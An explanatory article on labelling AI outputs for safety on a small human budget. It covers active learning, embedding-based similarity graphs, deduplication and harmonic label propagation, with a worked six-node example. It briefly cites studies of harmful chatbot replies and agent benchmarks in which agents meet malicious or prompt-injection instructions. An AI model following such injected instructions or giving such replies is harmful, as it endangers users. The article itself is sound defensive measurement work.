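# Labelling AI outputs for safety on a limited human budget with active learning and similarity graphs

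## The labelling task and the terms it uses

Safety labelling means deciding which of a language model's outputs are unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot, or a research team that has tested a new model with thousands of hostile prompts, soon has far more outputs than its staff can read. Two machine learning techniques help make better use of limited reviewing time. Active learning chooses which outputs reviewers read next, based on what the team already knows about the rest. A similarity graph links outputs that resemble one another, so that a label on one output also provides weaker evidence about its neighbours. The techniques work well together when unsafe outputs are rare and occur in groups of similar outputs, as when twenty users ask for the same thing in different words and the model gives them twenty versions of the same bad answer.

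### What reviewers label

A reviewer can judge a response alone, a response together with its prompt, or a whole transcript. The response alone is the quickest to read but often doesn't give enough context to judge. "That sounds like the right decision for you" is harmless after a message about changing jobs but dangerous after one about stopping insulin. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika with nine simulated users, who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder. They assessed each reply in the 1,674 exchanges together with the message before it, because validation that supports one user can harm another who is at risk. A language model classified 15.2% of the replies as harmful.

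Whether an answer is safe also depends on who is asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored the same health conversations with and without the user's accumulated profile, and the safety scores fell when the judge saw the profile. Part of the drop may come from the judge's instructions, since the version with the profile also added a step to summarise it. One case is still hard to dispute, because the chatbot gave a pregnant user specific medication doses and never advised her to consult a provider.

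Labelling only prompts saves effort, but a prompt's label is an unreliable guide to whether the response is harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled the 41,944 prompt-response pairs with a model judge, meaning a language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. About half the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the pairs were harmful, and the prompt and response labels matched on 50.46% of pairs. This probably overstates the mismatch, because in two of the four prompt collections "malicious" meant prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) rather than a request for something harmful. The variation between models is stronger evidence that prompt labels are not enough. Of the 509 prompts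 that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew it from exactly one, and only 18 drew it from all seven. Safe prompts can also draw harmful responses, which *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) calls "drift" in its comparison of prompt and response harm across 1,250 responses.

The sensible unit to label for a chatbot is therefore the prompt and response together, and "output" below means that pair. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools, need a longer unit. *ATBench* (2026) and *AgentDoG* (2026) both give one safe-or-unsafe verdict to the agent's whole record, and *AgentDoG* counts a record as safe if the agent met a malicious instruction and refused it. *SAGE* (2025) counts a whole conversation as problematic if it contains a single problematic reply. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) has annotators judge the full record and then mark the step at which the risk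 began.

Labels on single steps are harder to define. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) points out that marking every step of an attack as harmful confuses the aim of the task with what each step does, while marking the preparation as safe understates its role in the attack. As a compromise, it marks only the steps that directly carry out the attack as harmful, and it acknowledges that the other steps may still be risky. A team can use any of these conventions as long as it keeps to one. A graph that mixes single answers with forty-step transcripts would spread verdicts between items that reviewers judged by different standards.

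### What a written rule contains

A safety label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and its meaning is stable only if a written rule defines it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that classifies text by a policy the user supplies, says the policy should contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, avoiding words like "generally", and sending ambiguous cases to a person. *CoPE* (2025), which describes another labelling model, uses nearly the same format: a definition, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples. Human reviewers need this guidance as much as a model does.

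Most of the work is in the edge cases. Sometimes a model says it cannot help and then supplies harmful content anyway, and the two annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) labelled such responses inconsistently. The rule should classify these responses by the content they supply. It should also set a default label for outputs that remain ambiguous after discussion. The same two annotators labelled theirs non-harmful, which had little effect on their results because such cases made up fewer than 1% of the total. A team looking for unsafe outputs might reasonably label them harmful instead. Reviewers also have trouble with replies that fail to condemn harmful behaviour, which *SAGE* does not count as harmful for that reason alone.

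Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use much more detailed written rules. Their rule for harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines. It requires two labels on each conversation, one for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material that appears in the conversation). If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has intent without content. If the model summarises a forum thread in which people turn out to be coordinating abuse, it has content without intent. A team that wants to know what its model produces needs the content label, and a security team looking for repeat abusers needs the intent label. A single combined label would serve neither team, and separating the two later would require rereading every conversation.

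Berlin and Swanda argue, however, that a rule this detailed is more than a human annotator can hold in mind, and they use this to justify having models do the labelling. Three people who read their full rule disagreed on about 30% of conversations for non-violent crime and about 2% for hate speech. For human reviewers with minutes per item, a rule of about a page looks more workable, with rulings added as hard cases come up. Each time the team adds a ruling, it has to recheck earlier labels that the ruling might change.

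### Three purposes for the same labels

Teams have people label AI outputs to find unsafe ones, to train a filter, or to estimate how often a model produces unsafe outputs. Which outputs are worth labelling depends on the goal.

A team that wants to find unsafe outputs should read those most likely to be unsafe, since a verdict of "safe" gives it nothing to remove or repair. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes finding failures from measurement in the related problem of choosing which prompts to sample further after a first pass finds no failures. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review order should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how much of the budget the review would use. The evidence from its benchmark is mixed. With enough budget to review 20% of items,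 ranking by risk alone nearly tied with ranking by all these factors on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, under assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

A filter is a classifier that screens future outputs. It learns little from a hundred copies of one blatant violation, so its training data should include varied unsafe outputs, as well as safe ones that look unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that gathering enough examples for a traditional classifier can be slow and costly, and that a change of policy means training it again. Training is also harder when unsafe outputs are rare. Mishra and colleagues had 34,946 training pairs, more than most teams could label by hand, but only 3.6% were harmful, and plain training handled that imbalance badly. They compared several remedies, including resampling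 the data until harmful pairs made up 20%.

To estimate prevalence, the share of a pool of outputs that is unsafe, a team has to draw outputs at random with known probabilities. If reviewers read only suspicious outputs and find 40% of them unsafe, they have learned almost nothing about prevalence. Some outputs can be sampled at higher rates than others if the team corrects for it. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspected positives and 1,000 presumed negatives for each category, then reweighted the results to match production traffic. Even an exact prevalence figure describes only the outputs already collected. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts for which the chance of an unsafe response is around one in a million per attempt, so ten attempts per prompt would almost certainly produce no unsafe responses.

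### A running example

Suppose a team has a pool of 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (1%) are unsafe, though the team does not know how many. Its budget is 1,000 human labels. At two minutes each, these would take one reviewer a little over 33 hours, roughly a working week. Labelling the whole pool would take about 3,300 hours.

The example assumes one reader per output, but careful projects often use more than one. For *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), five of the authors labelled responses to 1,000 requests as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and three of them read each response. At two minutes per reading, that would take 100 hours.

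If the team uses its 1,000 labels on randomly chosen outputs, it will find about 10 unsafe ones, though the number could be 5 or 15 by chance. Either way, around 990 unsafe outputs stay in the pool, and 10 examples are far too few to train a useful filter.

The team therefore splits the budget. To find as many unsafe outputs as it can, it uses 700 labels on outputs it chooses. It keeps the other 300 for an audit sample, which it draws at random and uses only to measure error. The audit leaves fewer labels for finding unsafe outputs, since its 300 labels will turn up only three on average, with about a one in twenty chance of finding none. But the team needs the audit because it cannot use the 700 chosen labels to estimate how much it missed, having chosen those outputs for being suspicious.

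Even if all 700 outputs chosen for reading were unsafe, which no method will achieve, about 300 unsafe outputs would remain unread. The team can find those only by flagging unread outputs based on their similarity to outputs that someone has read.

Precision and recall measure how well the flagging works. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the team flags. If the pool contains 1,000 unsafe outputs and the team flags 1,500 outputs, 600 of them unsafe, precision is 40% and recall is 60%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a team that declared the entire pool safe would be right 99% of the time without finding any unsafe outputs.

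### The loop

The work runs in five steps: embed, link, label, spread, choose again.

The team first runs every output through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Texts that the model treats as similar get embeddings that are close together. The team then links each output to others with similar embeddings and gives closer pairs a heavier link. The resulting network is the similarity graph, and a cluster is a group of outputs more closely linked to each other than to the rest. Next, reviewers read and label a first batch of outputs, each of which becomes a seed.

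Label propagation then gives every unread output a score between 0 and 1, computed from the labels and scores of the outputs it is linked to. A higher score means the output is more likely to be unsafe. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) describes the aim as smoothness over the graph that respects the known labels, meaning that closely linked outputs should have similar scores and the scores should fit the reviewers' labels. Finally, the team applies a query strategy, a rule that ranks outputs for the next batch. The reviewers label that batch, and the loop repeats until the 700 labels run out.

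Suppose a reviewer reads an answer that explains how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and labels it 1. Forty outputs have strong links to it, so their scores rise. In the next round, reviewers read two of the forty. If both are unsafe, the team has some reason to flag the whole group after only three labels, or six minutes of reading. If one is a refusal, which may well be strongly linked to the first answer because it responds to the same question, the scores around it drop. The team then knows the group is mixed and should read more of it before flagging anything.

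*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee et al., 2025) describes the usual form of active learning. A team starts with a pool of unlabelled items and a fixed labelling budget. After each batch is labelled, the team adds it to the labelled set, retrains a predictive model and uses the model to pick the next batch. In the graph version, propagation replaces the predictive model, and recomputing the scores replaces retraining. Both versions suffer from what Xia and colleagues call the cold start, because there is nothing to rank by before the first labels arrive. At 1% prevalence, the cold start can continue past the first batch, since 50 outputs drawn at random have a 60% chance of including no unsafe output.

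### Origins and existing tests

Active learning and spreading labels over a graph both predate language models. Xia and colleagues' early sources for active learning include work by Cohn and colleagues from 1994 and a 2009 survey by Settles. *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), by Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, credits a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale with the strategy of labelling the items about which a text classifier is least confident. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) cites a 2003 method by Zhu and colleagues for spreading labels over a graph. Researchers have since combined the two ideas in other fields, and *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025) cites applications to radar images and to detecting water and sediment in multispectral images.

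An initial search and a repeat search of preprints in October 2026 found no published test that combined human labels, active selection, a similarity graph and propagation on language-model outputs. Such a system may still exist, because the repeat search did not cover the wider web or the news, and companies do not publish everything they run.

The closest deployed system, described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), reviews advertisements. It started with 400 million ad images from 30 days of traffic. It built a similarity graph around known violations to find candidates, removed duplicates and sampled for diversity, which left about 400,000 images. A language model that can read images labelled those, and the system copied the labels to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violating. It then used the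 new labels to select the next round of images. Overall, the system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads received under one policy on sexual content. It has every part of the loop except the human reviewers. But copying labels is easier between near-duplicate images than between AI answers, because a paraphrased answer resembles its original much less closely than a resized advert does.

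Other studies use parts of this approach. *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2024) places model-generated statements in a graph and infers missing labels from known ones, but its labels concern truth, not safety. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) clusters safety scenarios and picks informative ones from each cluster, but uses them to steer what a model generates. *Coherence-Driven Multimodal Safety Dialogue with Active Learning for Embodied Agents* (2024) also combines clustering with active learning, to train agents that talk users through safety hazards. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and model labels within active learning, on hate speech from TikTok. A team that wants to label model outputs this way has to take much of its evidence from studies of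 adverts, comments and posts, which people wrote and whose violations may cluster differently.

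## Building the similarity graph

Labels spread only along the graph's edges, so the way a team builds the graph limits how accurate the spread labels can be. Spreading one reviewer's label can correctly label dozens of outputs if the edges join outputs that a reviewer would judge alike, but it can mislabel just as many if the edges join outputs that merely discuss the same subject.

### Removing duplicates

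The team first removes exact duplicates, since reading the same text twice wastes a label. Copies often differ only in capital letters or stray spaces, so the team normalises each output before comparing them. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, converted prompts to one standard character encoding, ignored case and collapsed repeated spaces. A program can then compute a hash of each normalised output, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keep one output per hash.

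How much removing exact duplicates shrinks the pool varies. In Kadadekar's work with three public collections of responses labelled for safety, it shrank them by 0.3%, 2.9% and 10.6%. The team should record how many outputs each remaining text represents. Otherwise its audit sample will estimate the unsafe share of distinct texts, which may be quite different from the unsafe share of all the model's outputs.

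The graph has to compare prompts as well as responses. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici et al., 2023) gives the example of a street address, which may be harmful if the prompt asks about a chief executive and harmless if it asks about a nearby McDonald's. A graph that compared only responses could merge these two outputs and give them the same label.

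Jaccard similarity is a common measure for finding near duplicates. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of distinct runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two together. The cut-off should be strict, because a small edit can reverse the safety label. Two 200-word answers that differ only in whether a dose is 50 or 500 milligrams still have a Jaccard similarity of about 95%.

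Refusals used to be easy to remove at this stage. In 2023, Kour and colleagues did so by matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that this rate had fallen to 0–4% by early 2026. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that the wording of refusals varies, especially between generations of models. A pool from a current model may therefore still contain thousands of differently worded refusals after deduplication, and only the embedding can group them.

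### Why similar topics can mislead

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, treats them as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions matter. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Whatever accounts for most of the variation in the embeddings will dominate the result, and in ordinary text that is usually the topic rather than safety.

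In the Wi-Fi example, one response might refuse, explain the law and suggest asking the neighbour for the password, while another gives the steps. Both mention routers, passwords and neighbours, so their embeddings may well be close, yet a reviewer would give them opposite labels.

This effect can be large in argument retrieval. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well embedding models find statements that support or attack a given claim. With the strongest model they tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved statements were about the right claim but had the wrong stance. Further training cut this to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that general-purpose embeddings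 are also poor at telling a sentence from its negation.

Kadadekar's evidence is closer to the labelling task because it comes from model responses. Across the three collections and four embedding models, the average safe response and the average unsafe response had a cosine similarity between 0.825 and 0.999. Kadadekar's ranking test is more informative, because averages can be close even when individual neighbours share a label. In the two collections with human labels, the test compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so topic could not reveal the label. Scoring responses along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one 59% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 63% to 84%. The embeddings therefore hold some information about safety, but it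 has little effect on plain cosine similarity.

Outright refusals look easier to separate from unsafe answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that embeddings of the response alone mostly placed refusals and unsafe answers to the same prompt in separate clusters, with some overlap. Few of Kadadekar's safe responses were refusals (at most about 5% opened with a standard refusal phrase). The harder case seems to be a safe answer that engages with a dangerous subject, such as advice on securing a router that describes how people break into one.

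### What to embed

Embedding the response alone groups refusals together, whatever their subject. Nearly all refusals are safe, so a few labels may be enough to clear a large group. But this leaves out the context, which is what made the reply about insulin dangerous. Response-only embeddings are better suited to responses that have already been judged. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), for example, embedded responses that a model judge had found harmful and clustered them into types of failure.

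Embedding the prompt with the response restores the context but gives topic more weight, because two answers to the same question then share some of their text. When Kadadekar added the prompt, the embeddings separated safe from unsafe responses less well in 11 of 12 combinations of collection and embedding model. That test is unfavourable to prompts because it mostly compares answers to the same prompt. In an ordinary pool, some topics attract far more unsafe answers than others, and in the full versions of two collections, prompts alone gave a ranking score of 68% to 83%. Two of the embedding models read at most 256 and 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long prompt can also leave no room for the response. A team can avoid this by embedding the prompt and response separately and linking two outputs only if both parts are similar.

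A third choice is the hidden states of a safety classifier, the internal numbers it computes as it reads an output. These should place outputs close together when the classifier processes them as similarly harmful, even if their subjects differ. The results depend on which layer and which position in the text the team takes the hidden states from. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, found that leading safety classifiers rely on their last layer alone and miss useful information in earlier ones. In the chat models that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) studied, hidden states at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those a few tokens later clustered by whether the model refused it. Length may also distort the results, since *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites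 evidence that detectors built on hidden states are sensitive to it. If the classifier mistakes an unsafe output for a harmless one, that output will probably have harmless neighbours in the graph.

The team can instead have a language model summarise what each response does, then embed the summary. *Urania* (2025) embeds a single sentence of up to 20 words for each conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and the system embeds and clusters the answers. Processing 100,000 conversations, the size of the pool in the running example, cost an estimated $48.81. Clio assigned 94% of almost 20,000 synthetic conversations to the right category, but the categories were topics, so this is little evidence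 that it can separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

For safety labelling, the summary should describe what the response does, such as "gives steps for entering a network without permission" or "declines and suggests asking the owner". Summaries remove differences of style and length, but they can drop the one detail that makes an answer dangerous. Embeddings also handle negation badly, so those of "explains how to enter the network" and "declines to explain how to enter the network" may be close together. It is safer to have the model record separately whether each response refused, and to remove edges between refusals and non-refusals.

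All four choices reflect the point in *ClusterFusion* (2025) that a clustering task is underspecified until someone says which aspects of the text matter. Some newer embedding models accept that choice as an instruction. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) tests embeddings that represent text by topic, hatefulness or toxicity, depending on the instruction. The instruction may only partly work. *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt-steered embeddings remain entangled with the general-purpose embedding of the same text.

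*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the user more direct control. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's hidden states as a long list of features, most of which correspond to a concept a person can name. The user can keep only the features relevant to the question. However, the company that supplied the paper's autoencoder had removed many of the features for harmful concepts, which a reviewer of unsafe outputs would most want.

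None of these studies measured how well human safety labels spread over the resulting graph. A reasonable start is to build one graph from the summaries, with a separate refusal field, and another from the responses alone. The team can then use its first labels to test in which graph neighbours' labels agree more often.

### Finding neighbours at a reasonable cost

A pool of 100,000 outputs contains about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). Storing a four-byte similarity for each pair would take 20 gigabytes. If the team keeps only each output's 10 nearest neighbours, the graph has at most 1 million edges and fits in a few megabytes.

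Finding those neighbours exactly still means comparing all the pairs. At this size, with embeddings of 768 numbers, that takes about 4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size, so a pool of 400 million items has 16 million times as many.

Approximate neighbour search avoids most of the comparisons. One common method divides the embeddings into cells, each with a centre, and looks for an output's neighbours only in the cells whose centres are closest to it. If the team divides its 100,000 outputs into 1,000 cells of about 100 each and searches the nearest 10, each output needs about 2,000 comparisons (1,000 with the centres and 1,000 with outputs) instead of 99,999. Other methods compress the embeddings so that each comparison takes less computation. The search will miss some true neighbours,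 particularly those just across a cell boundary. The team can estimate how many by running the exact search for a few hundred outputs and comparing the two lists of neighbours.

A language model that reads two texts together can judge their similarity better than embeddings can, but running one on 5 billion pairs is impractical. *Best of both worlds* (Ahmadian and Kazemi, 2023) describes KwikBucks, which uses embeddings to shortlist likely matches and a limited number of model calls to check them. With model calls roughly proportional to the number of documents, its score for grouping similar texts was on average 45% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. But the model has to judge the right kind of similarity. When Sparacino and colleagues added an off-the-shelf model that rescored query and statement together, wrong-side results fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. Adding it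 to their specially trained embedding model raised them from 2% to 35.3%. A team using pairwise checks should ask the model whether the two outputs deserve the same safety label under the written rule.

### Choosing the edges and their weights

There are two standard rules for deciding which outputs to link. A distance threshold links every pair closer than some fixed distance, while a k-nearest-neighbour graph links each output to its k closest outputs, however far away they are.

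Thresholds work well when "close enough" has a stable meaning, as it does for resized copies of an image. They work less well for model outputs, which are dense in some regions and sparse in others. If 40,000 refusals all lie within the threshold of one another, they create about 800 million edges, while an unusual answer may have none. The right threshold also varies between embedding models, so a cut-off of 0.9 can mean very different things. In Kadadekar's tests, the cosine similarity between the average safe and average unsafe embeddings was 0.825 to 0.967 with two models built for comparing sentences, and at least 0.997 with embeddings taken from two general language models.

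A nearest-neighbour graph adapts to density and has a predictable size, but it links every output to something, even outputs that resemble nothing else in the pool. A large k also forces links outside small groups. If the model gave twenty versions of the same bad answer, each version's neighbours can all come from the other 19 when k = 10, but at least 11 must come from outside the group when k = 30. If unsafe outputs occur in small groups, a k of about 10 with a minimum similarity is a sensible first attempt. The minimum leaves some outputs with no neighbours, just as KwikBucks leaves unmatched documents on their own.

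A common choice for the weight of each remaining edge is the Gaussian weight:

w = exp(−d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between embeddings a and b, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. If the team scales every embedding to length 1, d² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so it can compute the weight directly from the cosine. With σ² = 0.2, a pair with cosine 0.9 gets a weight of 0.37, a pair at 0.8 gets 0.14, and a pair at 0.5 gets less than 0.01. With σ² = 1, the same pairs get 0.82, 0.67 and 0.37, so the pair at 0.5 counts nearly half as much as the pair at 0.9. Many practitioners set σ near the typical distance between an output and its kth neighbour, then adjust it when they have labels to test against.

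The last step is to make the graph symmetric, because nearest-neighbour lists often aren't. An odd answer about routers may have ten ordinary ones as its nearest neighbours without being among the ten nearest to any of them. The team can keep an edge if either output lists the other, which gives between 500,000 and 1 million edges for the pool when every output has ten neighbours. Or it can require both to list each other, which gives at most 500,000 edges and removes many doubtful links, but leaves more outputs isolated. The weights need no adjustment, because the Gaussian weight is the same in both directions.

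### Inspecting the result

Before labelling starts, the team should check the graph's connected components. A component is a set of outputs that can all reach one another along edges. Labels spread only along edges, so a component with no seed gets no information from the reviewers' work. If the graph has 3,000 components and the team can afford only 700 labels, it can't seed them all, so it should lower the minimum similarity or accept that some outputs will go unjudged. If one component holds nearly the whole pool, the team should look for clusters inside it.

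Reading a few outputs from each large group often reveals mistakes, such as a group whose members share only a language, a disclaimer or a list format. *CALLIOPE* (2026) checks clusters more systematically by giving a language model several conversation summaries from one cluster and one from another, and having it pick out the intruder. If it can't, the cluster probably has no clear theme. A harder version suits safety work better, in which the intruder is a response on the same topic that does something different, such as a refusal among sets of instructions. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) filters training data by arranging documents in a tree of clusters and having a language model read selected documents, so that a large group can be examined in smaller parts.

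### The Google Ads system

The system that Qiao and colleagues described in 2024 used many of these steps to cut 400 million ad images to the 400,000 or so that a language model reviewed. Its graph used a distance threshold. The system took neighbours of known violations and images from accounts with a record of violations. A chatbot company could similarly look at other outputs from the same user. Hashing removed duplicates, and further filters dropped inactive ads and images reviewed on earlier days. The sampling step then chose images that together covered as much of the graph as possible.

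At two minutes per image, human reviewers would have needed more than 13,000 hours to review the remaining images. Copying the model's labels to near duplicates then doubled the number of ads labelled as violating. It makes sense to use a looser standard for choosing candidates than for copying labels, because a poor candidate wastes one review, while a wrongly copied label may remove a legitimate ad.

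The reviewer was a language model working from prompts that policy experts had written and tested, so the doubling shows how widely its verdicts were copied and isn't evidence that a person would have agreed with each one. Qiao and colleagues also say that success depended strongly on how they represented the images. They report that cross-modal embeddings, which draw on more than one type of data, such as images and text, worked better than embeddings of one type, but they give no figures for the difference.

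Google's later published work kept the similarity search but changed how the system decides whether an image violates policy. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that used approximate neighbour search to compare each image with written descriptions of what a policy covers and excludes. The system decided clear matches automatically, a language model reviewed the uncertain ones, and people reviewed those on which the model had low confidence. The system still spread violation labels to visually similar images. In a test on tobacco ads, its precision was 90.8%, compared with 89.1% for an existing classifier. It found 63.4% of the violations that either method caught, while the classifier found 48.2%.

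In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe a Google method that clusters ads a model has already labelled and sends human experts close pairs with opposite labels, where similarity is most likely to mislead. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe another Google system, which retrieves examples for a language model to use when classifying an ad. They report that they can begin enforcing against a new type of violation within days. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) presents TikTok's production embedding search as a quick way to respond to new harmful trends, alongside the company's classifiers.

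## Spreading a few labels across the graph

Once reviewers have labelled a first batch, the team can use the graph to score every unread output. The standard method dates from 2003 and needs no training, only repeated averaging. It works well when most groups of similar outputs contain a label. When labels are very scarce, nearly all the scores end up close to a single value. A safety team has to plan for this because it starts with few labels, and even fewer of them are for unsafe outputs.

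### The harmonic solution

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, hold the score of each labelled output at its label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. They then choose the other scores to make this sum as small as possible:

E(f) = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

Here f_i is the score of output i, and w_ij is the weight of the edge between outputs i and j. The sum counts each edge twice, once in each direction, and the ½ corrects for that. An edge adds a lot to the sum if its weight is large and the outputs it joins have very different scores.

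To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to one unlabelled score and set it to zero:

2 Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j) = 0

Rearranging gives

f_i = Σ_j w_ij f_j / Σ_j w_ij

Each unlabelled output's score is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Mathematicians call a function with this property harmonic. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers averaged, so every score stays between 0 and 1. Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *GLL* that there is exactly one solution if the graph is connected. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece needs at least one label.

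The simplest way to compute the scores is to set every unread output to 0, replace each score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, reset the labelled outputs to their labels, and repeat until the scores stop changing. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) uses a procedure of this kind to find rare events. Zhu and colleagues also give the answer as a single matrix equation:

f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul f_l

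W is the table of edge weights, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each output's degree, the total weight of its edges. The subscripts u and l mark the unlabelled and labelled outputs. For a pool of 100,000, the inverse would have about 99,000 rows and columns and take up nearly 80 gigabytes. Repeated averaging only goes through the edges, at most a million in the 10-neighbour graph. In *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020), a closely related calculation on 70,000 images took about eight seconds on a laptop, so a team can easily rescore its pool after every batch. *DynLP* (2026) describes a way to update the scores in parallel batches for graphs that keep changing.

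An unread output's score is also the probability that a random walk starting there ends at an output labelled "unsafe". The walk moves along the edges, taking heavier edges more often, and stops at the first labelled output it reaches.

### A six-node example

Suppose there are six outputs in two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F. Every edge within a triangle has weight 1, and a single edge of weight 0.1 joins C to D. Reviewers have labelled A unsafe and F safe. If each letter stands for that output's score, the averaging rule gives four equations:

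B = (1 + C) / 2

C = (1 + B + 0.1D) / 2.1

D = (0.1C + E) / 2.1

E = D / 2

Putting the last equation into the third gives D = C/16. Putting the first into the second gives 1.6C = 1.5 + 0.1D, so C = 16/17, or 0.941. Repeated averaging gets to the same place:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
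| Round 3 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0 |

After ten rounds, every score is within 0.001 of its final value. The scores differ sharply between the triangles because a walker at C has only a 1 in 21 chance of crossing to D on the next step.

The result depends heavily on that one weak edge. If its weight were 1 instead of 0.1, C would score 0.714 and D 0.286. It also depends on having labels of both kinds. If F had no label, every output would score exactly 1, including the three in the far triangle, because a walker could stop only at A. In any connected piece of the graph with a single seed, every output gets the seed's score, so one unsafe label in a piece of 500 outputs gives all 500 a score of 1, regardless of how similar they are to the output someone read.

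If a reviewer reads C and finds it safe, this third label lowers B's score from 0.971 to 0.5 and the scores of D and E to 0.

### Allowing for mistaken labels

The harmonic solution treats every label as certain. Label spreading, which Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, introduced, lets the given labels move. Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, state its update rule as

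F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y

Y has one column for unsafe labels and one for safe labels, with a 1 wherever a reviewer gave that label and 0 everywhere else. S contains the edge weights, each divided by the square root of the product of the two outputs' degrees. In each round, an output takes a share α of its new values from its neighbours and the remaining 1 − α from its own label, if it has one. The values settle at

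F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. An output's score is its unsafe value divided by the sum of its unsafe and safe values.

In the six-node graph, suppose reviewers label A and B unsafe and F safe, but mistakenly label C safe. With fixed labels, C stays at 0, so D and E also end at 0. With label spreading and α = 0.9, C ends at 0.59 and is classed as unsafe, because its two unsafe neighbours outweigh the mistaken label. With α = 0.5, C ends at 0.39 and is still classed as safe.

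But C might also be a refusal among dangerous instructions, in which case the reviewer was right. The calculation can't distinguish a mistake from a real exception, so it makes sense to use label spreading to find labels that differ from those around them and send those outputs for a second reading, without overwriting the labels automatically.

The value of α also controls how far a label spreads, since each step along a path multiplies the label's influence by α. At α = 0.9, a label keeps 35% of its influence after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty.

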